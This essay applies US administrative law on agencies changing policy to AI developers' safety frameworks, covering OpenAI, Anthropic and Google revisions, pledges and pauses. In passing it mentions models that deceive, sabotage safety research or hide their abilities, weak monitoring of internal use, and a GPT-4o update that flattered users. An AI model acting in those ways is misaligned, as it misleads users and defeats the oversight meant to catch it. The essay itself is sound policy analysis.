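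The singer Cher swore at the 2002 Billboard Music Awards, which Fox broadcast live, and the television personality Nicole Richie swore at the next year's ceremony. In 2004, in a case about a different awards show, the FCC decided that a single expletive could be indecent. It later found both Fox broadcasts indecent but fined no one. A federal appeals court in New York set that decision aside because it thought the FCC had not adequately justified its new policy. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 5–4.

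The FCC had been open about what it was doing. It had acknowledged that it was breaking new ground and had disavowed its earlier, more lenient decisions. The Supreme Court held that an agency must ordinarily "display awareness that it is changing position". It may not depart from a policy silently, or disregard rules that are still on the books. (When it must also give more detailed reasons is a separate matter.)

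The Court derived this from the general duty to give reasons. An agency that does not acknowledge changing its policy cannot have explained why it did. Its reasons might support the new policy taken alone, but nobody could tell whether officials had considered what they were giving up. Silence also leaves people unsure which rule applies to them, and those who would have objected may not learn of the change until it is too late to do so.

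On this point the Court cited *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 case about the Watergate tapes. The Attorney General had issued a regulation giving a special prosecutor the power to contest the president's claims of privilege. The Attorney General could have revoked the regulation, but the Court held that the executive branch had to respect it while it remained in force. By the same principle, officials can follow a rule or repeal it, but ignoring a rule that is still in force is a failure to comply rather than a change.

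An agency can easily display awareness of a policy change, because it does not have to apologise or agree that the old policy was better. But admitting the change does not make every use of the new policy fair. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the justices threw out the findings against Fox because the broadcasts had taken place before the FCC changed its policy, and Fox had no fair notice of the new rule. A developer should announce a change openly before acting on it, while people can still adjust.

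### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes it as the first release that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating triggers safeguards, and the card describes at length those that protect against customers who might use the model for hacking.

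The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued a High rating also required protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group saw no evidence that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

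OpenAI had anticipated the problem in a note near the end of the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require safeguards for any use of the model inside the company. It had meant the safeguards to apply only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the note said, and future versions of the framework would make this more explicit.

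Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. If they are right, OpenAI violated its policy and announced a new one at the same time. If OpenAI is right that the wording was ambiguous, it made a clarification, but it chose the less demanding of two readings on the day the choice first mattered.

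Courts are wary of agencies in this position. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous after a careful reading. The interpretation must also reflect the agency's considered judgement, not just its convenience in the case at hand. OpenAI's reading was convenient. In its favour, the company published the note with the model instead of waiting for a complaint.

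OpenAI's reading also left a lot to its own judgement. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous tasks. OpenAI treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason to go ahead, but it was more cautious about hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold there either, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

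The card also says that OpenAI did have automated systems that reviewed how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment, although it took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

On the available evidence, this looks more like a change than a clarification. OpenAI accepts that readers could have understood the text as setting the stricter rule, and the outsiders who checked the text thought that was the only rule it contained. Disclosing the new reading was much better than staying silent, but OpenAI presented it as what the company had meant all along, so it did not admit a change.

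OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that California's new law, SB 53, lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as the company does not violate the plan or lie about it. The law does require a published justification for a "material modification", which gives companies a reason to reinterpret a plan rather than amend it. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing at least six weeks after the release, noted that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model ships.

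### Anthropic's minor revisions

In May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed a single footnote. The footnote listed the attackers that the company did not promise to stop under its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection for the weights of its more dangerous models. Before the change, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people who were both very capable and working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

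Replacing "both" with "either" weakened the standard considerably. The new exclusion covers a skilled engineer who wants to sell the weights and a less skilled employee whom a foreign government is blackmailing, neither of whom the old one covered. The change mattered immediately, because eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

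Anthropic admitted the change. Its announcement shows the old and new exclusions side by side, and the company published a redline, a copy of the policy that marks every altered word. It called the revision "minor", which is debatable, but readers have the facts they need to disagree.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, contained two updates that Anthropic presented as clarifications. One concerned the threshold for automated AI research. The old wording referred to doubling the pace of progress, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve.

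The label seems fair here, because the original words were about progress and the chosen reading is the more natural one. But that reading is also less strict. Progress depends partly on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace of progress. A model would therefore tend to reach the threshold sooner under the reading Anthropic rejected, and anyone who had relied on that reading lost something. Anthropic published both readings and said which one it meant, so those people could find out that theirs had been rejected.

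In the other update, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause development even when its policy did not require it to. This only clarified the policy, since version 3.0 had not prohibited pausing.

Not all of Anthropic's summaries are as informative. In the one for version 3.3, nearly two months later, Anthropic said it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers couldn't tell from that phrase whether a model would now reach the threshold earlier or later. The redline shows the altered words, but readers have to work out the effect for themselves.

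### Promises that disappear

Google dropped its pledge on weapons more quietly. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company published a set of AI principles. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a new set that had no such list.

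Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote a blog post to accompany the new principles. They said the company was updating its principles and described how far AI had spread since 2018. They also wrote about a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and about companies and governments working together on AI that supports national security. They did not say that Google had removed its pledge on weapons, so journalists had to compare the two versions to find this out.

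Under the old principles Google could not build a guidance system for a lawful missile, and under the new ones it can, so this was clearly a change. Google could point out that the new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but many weapons are lawful. Google did not admit the change in the post. Someone who learns that a company has "updated" its principles knows to look for a difference, but does not know what the company has given up. The passage about national security reads like a reason for dropping the pledge, which makes it stranger that the post never mentions the pledge.

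OpenAI's promise of computing power to its "superalignment" team lapsed without a new document or an announcement that the pledge had been withdrawn. The company set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

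The wording makes it hard to prove a breach. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, which became a much smaller fraction of its total as the company grew. It did not say how it would spread that amount over the four years, or promise to report on it. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that the pledge is not yet due. In principle, it could meet the target through safety work elsewhere in the company.

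A company should treat its position as changed when it decides not to keep a promise, and it should tell people then. If it waits for the deadline, it can keep the credit for the promise long after giving up on it. Outsiders may not know when that happens, but the company does. If OpenAI had moved the promised computing power to other safety teams in 2024, it could have shown this with one sentence and a figure.

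### Pauses announced in an essay

Anthropic's latest commitments are harder to classify because they appeared outside its policy. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive published an essay about slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on his personal website (Amodei, 2026). He proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them, steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

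Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

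These steps make Anthropic's practice stricter, so the company owes little explanation for adopting them. Explaining will be harder when it ends them. The training delay has an end date, and if Anthropic begins pretraining in January, it will have done what it announced. The release pause ends only when a condition is met. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, but outsiders have no measure of that standard, so when the next model goes on general release, they will have to trust that the classifiers are good enough.

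The 14-day wait is the easiest commitment to abandon, because Anthropic adopted it as an experiment. The company could drop it after one model and truthfully say the experiment was over. Yet it may be the most valuable of the commitments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the benefit of the wait depends on Anthropic continuing it.

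Anthropic's policy gives little protection here. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, which suggests it may also resume whenever it thinks fit. The company's promise to record changes in a changelog covers only the policy's text, not its chief executive's essays. Under the Supreme Court's approach in the e-cigarette case, where a statement appears would matter less than its wording, since the Court was willing to look for commitments in informal guidance. But "experiment" and "hope to formalize" are the sort of hedges that led the Court to side with the FDA.

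An essay is also easier to misread than a policy with defined terms. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay in releasing the company's latest model, but Amodei had written about training the next one. On the forum where StanislavKrym posted the passage, a commenter asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from the ordinary gap between training runs. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a false statement this public.

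Anthropic has not promised to keep these restraints permanently, and it would be unfair to treat it as if it had. But it has told the public that they are in place, and people will assume they continue until they hear otherwise. If the company ends the 14-day wait, it should announce that and report what it learned from the experiment, because ending it without doing so would be a lapse.

### Two tests

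To decide whether a developer has changed its position, an outsider can work through three steps:

1. Find what the developer presented as a commitment, in any document or public statement, and ask how a careful reader would have understood it then.
2. Choose a specific situation that the commitment covered.
3. Compare what the developer had to do in that situation before with what it has to do, or in practice does, now.

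If the answers differ, and the old wording did not leave the choice to the developer, the developer has either changed its position or broken its commitment. It can show that it changed its position by pointing to a dated decision to adopt the new rule. If it cannot, outsiders should treat the difference as a failure to comply or a lapse. When the old wording was ambiguous, the developer can fairly call its choice a clarification only if a careful reader could have expected that choice and the developer sets out both readings before the choice affects a model it wants to release.

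An announcement admits a change if someone who reads only the announcement can tell what the developer used to promise, that the promise no longer holds, and from what date. A redline is useful evidence but is not enough alone, because readers may not see what the new words allow. Calling a policy "updated" or "refined" is not enough either. One sentence would usually do. Google could have written, "Since 2018 we have promised not to build weapons, and from today we no longer make that promise."

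## Reasons that match the evidence and the alternatives

A developer can announce a change openly and still give a poor reason for it. Courts expect an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The leading case on what makes a reason good enough is about seatbelts.

### Airbags and automatic seatbelts

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to "passive restraints", which work without the occupant doing anything. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which were attached to the door and needed no buckling. Over about 60 official notices, the department imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed a passive-restraint rule. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between the two devices. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway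 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

In 1981, with the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA rescinded the rule before it had taken effect. The agency had assumed in 1977 that 60% of new cars would have airbags. Manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify spending about $1 billion. It also feared that people who had paid for useless belts would turn against safety rules in general.

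Insurance companies sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had made a plain mistake by not discussing the obvious response to people detaching their belts, which was to require airbags. The agency still considered airbags effective but had not written a single sentence about requiring them. The Court did not expect officials to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the rule that NHTSA was abolishing.

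The justices split 5–4 over the belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts were more than twice as likely to wear them as drivers with ordinary belts. NHTSA discounted these results because the cars with automatic belts would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The Court left that judgement to the agency. But the majority thought NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia on belt use. People have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate.

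The Court also listed the ways in which an explanation normally fails. An agency acts arbitrarily if it:

1. relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
2. entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem
3. gives a reason that runs counter to the evidence it has
4. gives a reason so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it

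The list needs one adjustment for AI developers, because Congress has not told them what to consider when they write their frameworks. The nearest substitute is the purpose the developer has announced. If a company says its framework exists to prevent catastrophes, it cannot give bad publicity as its reason for dropping a test.

### When new facts contradict old ones

Some lower courts required agencies to justify a change in policy more fully than a brand-new policy. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a case about swearing on television. An agency must have good reasons for its new policy and believe it is better than the old one, but it does not have to prove that its new reasons beat its earlier ones. The Court took a deliberate change as sufficient evidence of that belief.

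However, an agency owes a more detailed justification in some cases, such as when people have seriously relied on the old policy or when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones. The agency then has to explain why it is disregarding facts it used to act on.

Suppose an AI developer requires strict safeguards for any model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus. If it relaxes them because it now cares more about helping medical researchers, its priorities have changed, and it only needs to explain why plainly. If it relaxes them because it thinks it overstated the risk, it is contradicting something it told the public, so readers need to know what was wrong with the earlier finding, such as a badly designed test or a result that later experiments failed to repeat. A developer that says it set a threshold too low owes the same explanation, since it presumably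 had a reason for setting it there. Without this requirement, a company could avoid the safeguards tied to any threshold by deciding that the threshold was a mistake just as a model approached it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission lost a case on this point in 2024. When it issued a rule in 2020 on the firms that advise shareholders how to vote, it found that the rule did not threaten the timeliness or independence of their advice. Two years later it cited those same risks as grounds for rescission. A federal appeals court set aside part of the rescission because the commission had not adequately justified contradicting its own finding, according to a summary by the legal website Justia.

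Two decisions from August 2026 help show how much explanation is enough. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), railway companies asked the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The agency had decided against such a rule in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. The companies argued that the new rule contradicted this finding and so needed a more detailed justification. They lost 2–1. The majority held that there was no existing policy to change, because another court had already thrown out the 2019 decision.

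The majority added that the agency's reasons would have been good enough anyway. The agency had gone back to six research reports whose concerns it had played down in 2019. It also cited longer freight trains, some nearly three miles long, and a rate of accidents caused by human error that rose more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in dissent that the agency was using much the same data as before and had never connected the new trends to crew size. She had a point, because a rise in human error does not show that a second person would prevent it. The majority found the connection in public comments, including testimony from a former engineer whose conductor had saved a child on the track by running out onto the front of the locomotive.

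Nine days later Branch wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026), which the government lost. The department had approved a joint venture between Delta and Aeroméxico in 2016 after studying the whole US–Mexico market and 1,687 pairs of cities within it. In 2025 it withdrew the approval because of conditions at one airport in Mexico City. The department may have had a good reason for narrowing its analysis so sharply, but it did not explain one to the court's satisfaction. A developer can likewise reach a new conclusion about a risk by measuring it differently, and if it does, it should justify the new method as well as the conclusion.

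Pierce (2026) warns in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the Supreme Court could weaken or even eliminate agencies' duty to give reasons, along with the related duty to explain changes. That would matter a great deal to agencies but less to AI developers, whose duty to explain never came from the Administrative Procedure Act.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The table compares the first version, a beta (OpenAI, 2023), with the revised version (OpenAI, 2025).

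| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework |
| Release | Only if the model scores "medium" or below with its safeguards in place | A "High" model may be released if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Checking safeguards | Run the tests for dangerous capabilities again on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard separately |
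| Helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat | "High", or "critical" if the threat is highly dangerous | "Critical" if the threat is highly dangerous |
| Proposals to change the framework | Staff must summarise the evidence for and against | No such requirement |

In 2023 OpenAI graded a model's power to persuade on four levels. At "medium", a model could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At "high", it could match "a country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. At "critical", it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI said this would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI described the risks it tracked, including persuasion, as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

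Under the 2025 version, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new (people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

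*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the revision, lists what the company would do about persuasion instead. It would rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and keep investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the decision looked like a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, said that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could fairly answer Radsch that the framework is for catastrophes and that the company protects individual users in other ways. Etzioni's objection is harder to answer because OpenAI published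 no evidence with the revision about how persuasive its models were or might become.

The decision does reasonably well on parts of the *State Farm* list. It is not implausible, because persuasion usually works slowly and a company can close the accounts behind an influence campaign halfway through, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. The reason also doesn't clearly run counter to the evidence, since nobody had shown that an AI model's persuasive power had caused a catastrophe. Severity is also a proper consideration in a framework about severe harm.

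The appeal to society-wide solutions is weaker, because biological weapons call for such solutions too, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. It also promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness if its models reach the "Critical" biological level.

OpenAI does worst on the alternatives. In the same revision, it created "Research Categories" for dangers that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there and explained why in a full paragraph, but it did not move persuasion there or explain why not. It could also have kept tracking only the "critical" level of persuasion, the superhuman kind it had once described as a weapon. Like NHTSA with airbags, OpenAI passed over an option already in its own document.

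Under the rule from *Fox*, OpenAI also owed a more detailed justification. In 2023 it told the public that persuasion belonged among the tripwires for catastrophe, which it defined much as it does now, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. So the new definition does not explain why persuasion no longer counts. OpenAI may have included persuasion too hastily, or learned from its tests that the higher levels were further off than it had thought, and either would have been a respectable reason. Its 2023 rules required staff who proposed a change to summarise the evidence on both sides, but OpenAI published no such summary with the revision.

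In 2023, the old category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access), and both now appear in the Research Categories as things a model might do to undermine its safeguards or carry out an attack on its own. But the measures OpenAI offered to replace the rest of the category mostly govern what people do with a model after its release. None of them commits the company to measuring how persuasive a model is before release, or to withholding it if the results are alarming.

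Ten days after the revision, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that showed a milder form of manipulation, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It withdrew the update within a week. In its account of what went wrong, it said it would start treating problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. The September 2025 edition of the Model Spec ruled out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The next month, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard pre-release tests.

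These steps partly answer the critics, and the tests before release are a real improvement. But the steps mostly concern how a model treats the person using it. The 2023 "high" level covered a model that could sway a country, and none of these documents restored a threshold for that.

### The old ceiling of "medium"

Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. In the 2025 changelog, the company said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd reason, since "medium" had marked the limit for release. OpenAI may have meant that only the line between "medium" and "high" ever made a difference, and it did keep a "High" threshold. That would explain why it dropped the label, but not why it changed the test.

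OpenAI gave a better reason further down the list, where it called rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It did not say what the flaw was, but one is easy to see. Suppose engineers take a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent and train it to refuse such questions. The model will do badly on a test about nerve agents, even if a trick the testers have not thought of would get past the refusals. It makes more sense to ask how well the refusals resist such tricks, whether monitoring would catch someone who got through, and whether customer checks would keep out the most dangerous people.

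This reason is relevant, plausible, and consistent with what people know about how models behave. Unlike the transportation department in the Delta case, OpenAI gave at least a short explanation for changing its method. It was also at least as strict as before about the most dangerous models. It promised to stop developing any "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas in 2023 it could continue development if safeguards brought the model's score down to "high".

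But OpenAI did not discuss the loss of a fixed limit. Under the old rule, outsiders could compare a published score with the limit, "medium". Now the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and top management makes the final decision. OpenAI says it will set pass marks for each safeguard but does not promise to publish them. It could have adopted the better tests and kept a public limit on the remaining risk, and it should have explained why it did not. Still, a court would probably accept this explanation, because judges uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can follow how the agency reached it.

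OpenAI gave no reason for a change to its biological and chemical thresholds. In 2023 a model counted as "high" if it helped an expert develop any new threat. OpenAI explained at the time that even a weak new threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones, for which vaccines and other defences might not exist. In 2025 it narrowed this to new threats that were "highly dangerous". In the changelog's twelve entries, OpenAI neither mentions this change nor explains what was wrong with its earlier reasoning.

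Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained of a similar omission. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models with extra training for a particular kind of misuse. In 2025, it mentioned such training only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release a model's weights. In the changelog, it said it was providing "more detail" on its methods.

### Deciding without good evidence

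Developers may reply that the science is too young to meet this standard. In 2023 OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative". A company that sets a threshold by guesswork but needs solid evidence to move it is stuck with its first guess. It might also be tempted to justify a judgement call with numbers that mean very little.

Courts do not require proof for a reason to be good, which weakens this objection. In *State Farm*, the car manufacturers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule would work was enough to justify dropping it. The U.S. Supreme Court partly agreed, holding that an agency may revoke a safety standard because of serious uncertainty if it explains the available evidence and how it reached its decision from that evidence. The agency cannot merely recite "substantial uncertainty", and it should generally explain why it is acting now instead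 of looking for more evidence first.

In *Fox*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not expect the broadcasting regulator to have a study in which researchers deliberately exposed some children to swearing for years and shielded others from it, because nobody could run one. The Court distinguished evidence an agency cannot get from evidence it could easily have collected.

In the train case, the Eleventh Circuit went further and quoted an earlier judge's remark that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". This reasoning helps a developer that adds a safeguard on thin evidence much more than a developer that removes one. A developer that removes a safeguard because the risk is uncertain has to explain why that uncertainty justifies the removal.

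Evidence about persuasion was available in 2025. OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion before major releases, and had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" in that category less than two months before the revision. It could have described what those tests found and why the results no longer seemed worth acting on.

When the evidence really is missing, a developer can say so. OpenAI did this well in the same revision when it discussed nuclear weapons. It explained that nobody can fully study how they are developed outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build one would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It said it would keep building safeguards against dangerous requests and consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk. Readers can disagree with the decision, but they know what OpenAI was unsure about and what it planned to do in the meantime.

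## The interests of people who relied on the old policy

A developer can admit a change and give good reasons for it but still leave someone worse off for having believed the old policy. That person has a reliance interest only if they acted on the belief, for instance by taking a job or buying equipment that makes less sense once the policy changes.

Suppose a city announces that it will keep a tram line running, and a baker opens a shop beside one of the stops. If she had a contract with the city, she could sue for breach and claim the profits she expected. Without one, she might try promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, that person did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. US courts very rarely allow this claim against the government. Her reliance interest is a weaker claim than either.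 The city must consider her shop before it closes the line, but it may still close it. A neighbour who hoped the tram would raise the value of his house, but did nothing in response, has no reliance interest.

### Overtime at the car dealership

Service advisors at car dealerships listen to customers describe problems with their cars and sell them repairs. Federal law requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week but exempts car salesmen and mechanics, and service advisors don't clearly belong to either group. In 1970 the Department of Labor said the exemption did not cover them. Several courts disagreed, and in 1978 the department accepted that it did. It confirmed the new position in 1987 and proposed in 2008 to write it into its regulations. Then in 2011 it issued a final rule excluding them from the exemption again.

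In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), service advisors who worked on commission sued a Mercedes-Benz dealership near Los Angeles for overtime. The Supreme Court noted in its opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that dealerships and advisors had negotiated pay plans since 1978 on the understanding that advisors were exempt from overtime requirements. A new rule ending that exemption could force the industry to redo those plans and expose dealerships to claims for unpaid overtime. The Court took that risk into account even though a separate exemption for commission workers, or a good-faith defence, might have protected some dealerships.

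The department had mentioned a trade association's comment about the industry's reliance, and said it had "carefully considered" all the comments. But its reason for the new rule was little more than an assertion that the statute did not cover service advisors. The Court said that such a brief explanation might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of reliance. It told the lower court to interpret the statute without deferring to the rule, and two years later the Supreme Court itself decided that the advisors were exempt.

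Justice Ginsburg agreed with the 2016 decision but wrote separately to stress that it left the law on changes of position as it was. The department could have ended the dealerships' overtime exemption if it had explained why.

### The end of DACA

The dealerships mostly stood to lose money, but the immigrants affected in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) stood to lose their jobs and might have been deported. In 2012 the department had created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) for unauthorised immigrants who had come to the country as children. It let them work legally and protected them from deportation for two years, after which they could apply to renew. About 700,000 people used it.

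In September 2017 Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. People whose protection expired within six months could renew it once more, and everyone else would keep theirs until it ran out.

The Court set Duke's decision aside by 5–4, finding two mistakes. The Attorney General's legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, but Duke had not considered withdrawing only those and keeping the protection from deportation. This resembled the road safety agency's failure to consider airbags. She had also ignored how people had relied on the programme. According to the people who sued, DACA recipients had begun degrees and careers, bought homes and had children because of it. They said that ending it would also affect the recipients' 200,000 US-citizen children and employers who had spent money training recipients.

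The government replied that nobody was entitled to rely on DACA, because the memorandum that created it "conferred no substantive rights" and gave protection for only two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that these disclaimers might weaken the reliance, but he knew of no authority for the idea that they automatically ruled it out. He found that the department should have considered how much they mattered but had not.

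Roberts described what the department had to do. It had to assess whether people had relied on the programme, determine whether their interests were significant, and weigh those interests against its other concerns. He also suggested some softer options that Duke might have considered:

- a longer period for renewals, so that people had time to reorganise their lives
- later end dates for people in the middle of a degree, military service or medical treatment
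- an instruction to immigration officers to give weight to reliance in individual cases

The department did not have to adopt any of these. It could have decided that the disclaimers made reliance unjustified, or that its other concerns mattered more.

Duke's six-month window for renewals did not count as considering reliance, because she had allowed it only to deal with "administrative complexities". Similarly, if a developer delays a new safety policy by a month because its lawyers need the time, customers might benefit, but the delay would not show that anyone had thought about them.

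### When reliance is too weak to count

Reliance also has to be serious and reasonable. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, e-cigarette manufacturers had at most a belief about how the agency would use its enforcement discretion, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Court said its earlier cases had set "a much higher bar" and gave the decades of reliance in *Encino* as an example.

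People can claim to have relied on an AI safety framework even though the oldest dates only from 2023. DACA was only five years old when Duke ended it, and its recipients had a stronger case than the manufacturers because the government had granted each of them protection and they had made long-term decisions because of it. The length of time matters, but so do how firmly the policy invited people to depend on it and how hard their decisions are to undo.

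### Cancelled grants and wind permits

Courts have had many chances to apply these ideas since early 2025, when federal agencies began cancelling research grants in large numbers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended hundreds of them with template letters. A judge in Massachusetts found no evidence that the agency had considered researchers' reliance, and a three-judge panel of the First Circuit refused, in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Kennedy* (2025), to suspend his ruling.

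Researchers had said that a sudden end to funding would ruin long-running studies, force them to kill laboratory animals and delay treatment for patients in clinical trials. The government argued that it had accounted for researchers' reliance on the funding by offering extra money where necessary. Its evidence was one sentence in one letter, under which a university could ask for money to protect patients and animals while it closed a project down. The judges pointed out that this guaranteed nothing, did not address years of research and millions of hours of work, and did not show that officials had thought about those things before they acted.

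The researchers won at first, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court let the terminations go ahead while leaving in place the ruling against the guidance behind them, according to Crowell's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*. A majority thought challenges to cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and money disputes with the government. Woolhandler (2026) argues that the Massachusetts judge was right to review the terminations for arbitrariness.

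Other appeal courts have since ruled against grant recipients. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit overturned orders protecting grants to six cities and 13 nonprofit groups (Sorg, 2026, *Trump's Grant Terminations Upheld by Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals*). In the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), University of California researchers had lost grants through form letters that gave no reasons specific to their projects. The court held that they had probably sued in the wrong court, so it did not decide whether the letters were adequate. It did protect, on free-speech grounds, researchers who had probably lost their grants because of their viewpoints.

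The grant recipients had trouble getting a court to hear their arguments about reliance because their claims looked so much like contract claims.

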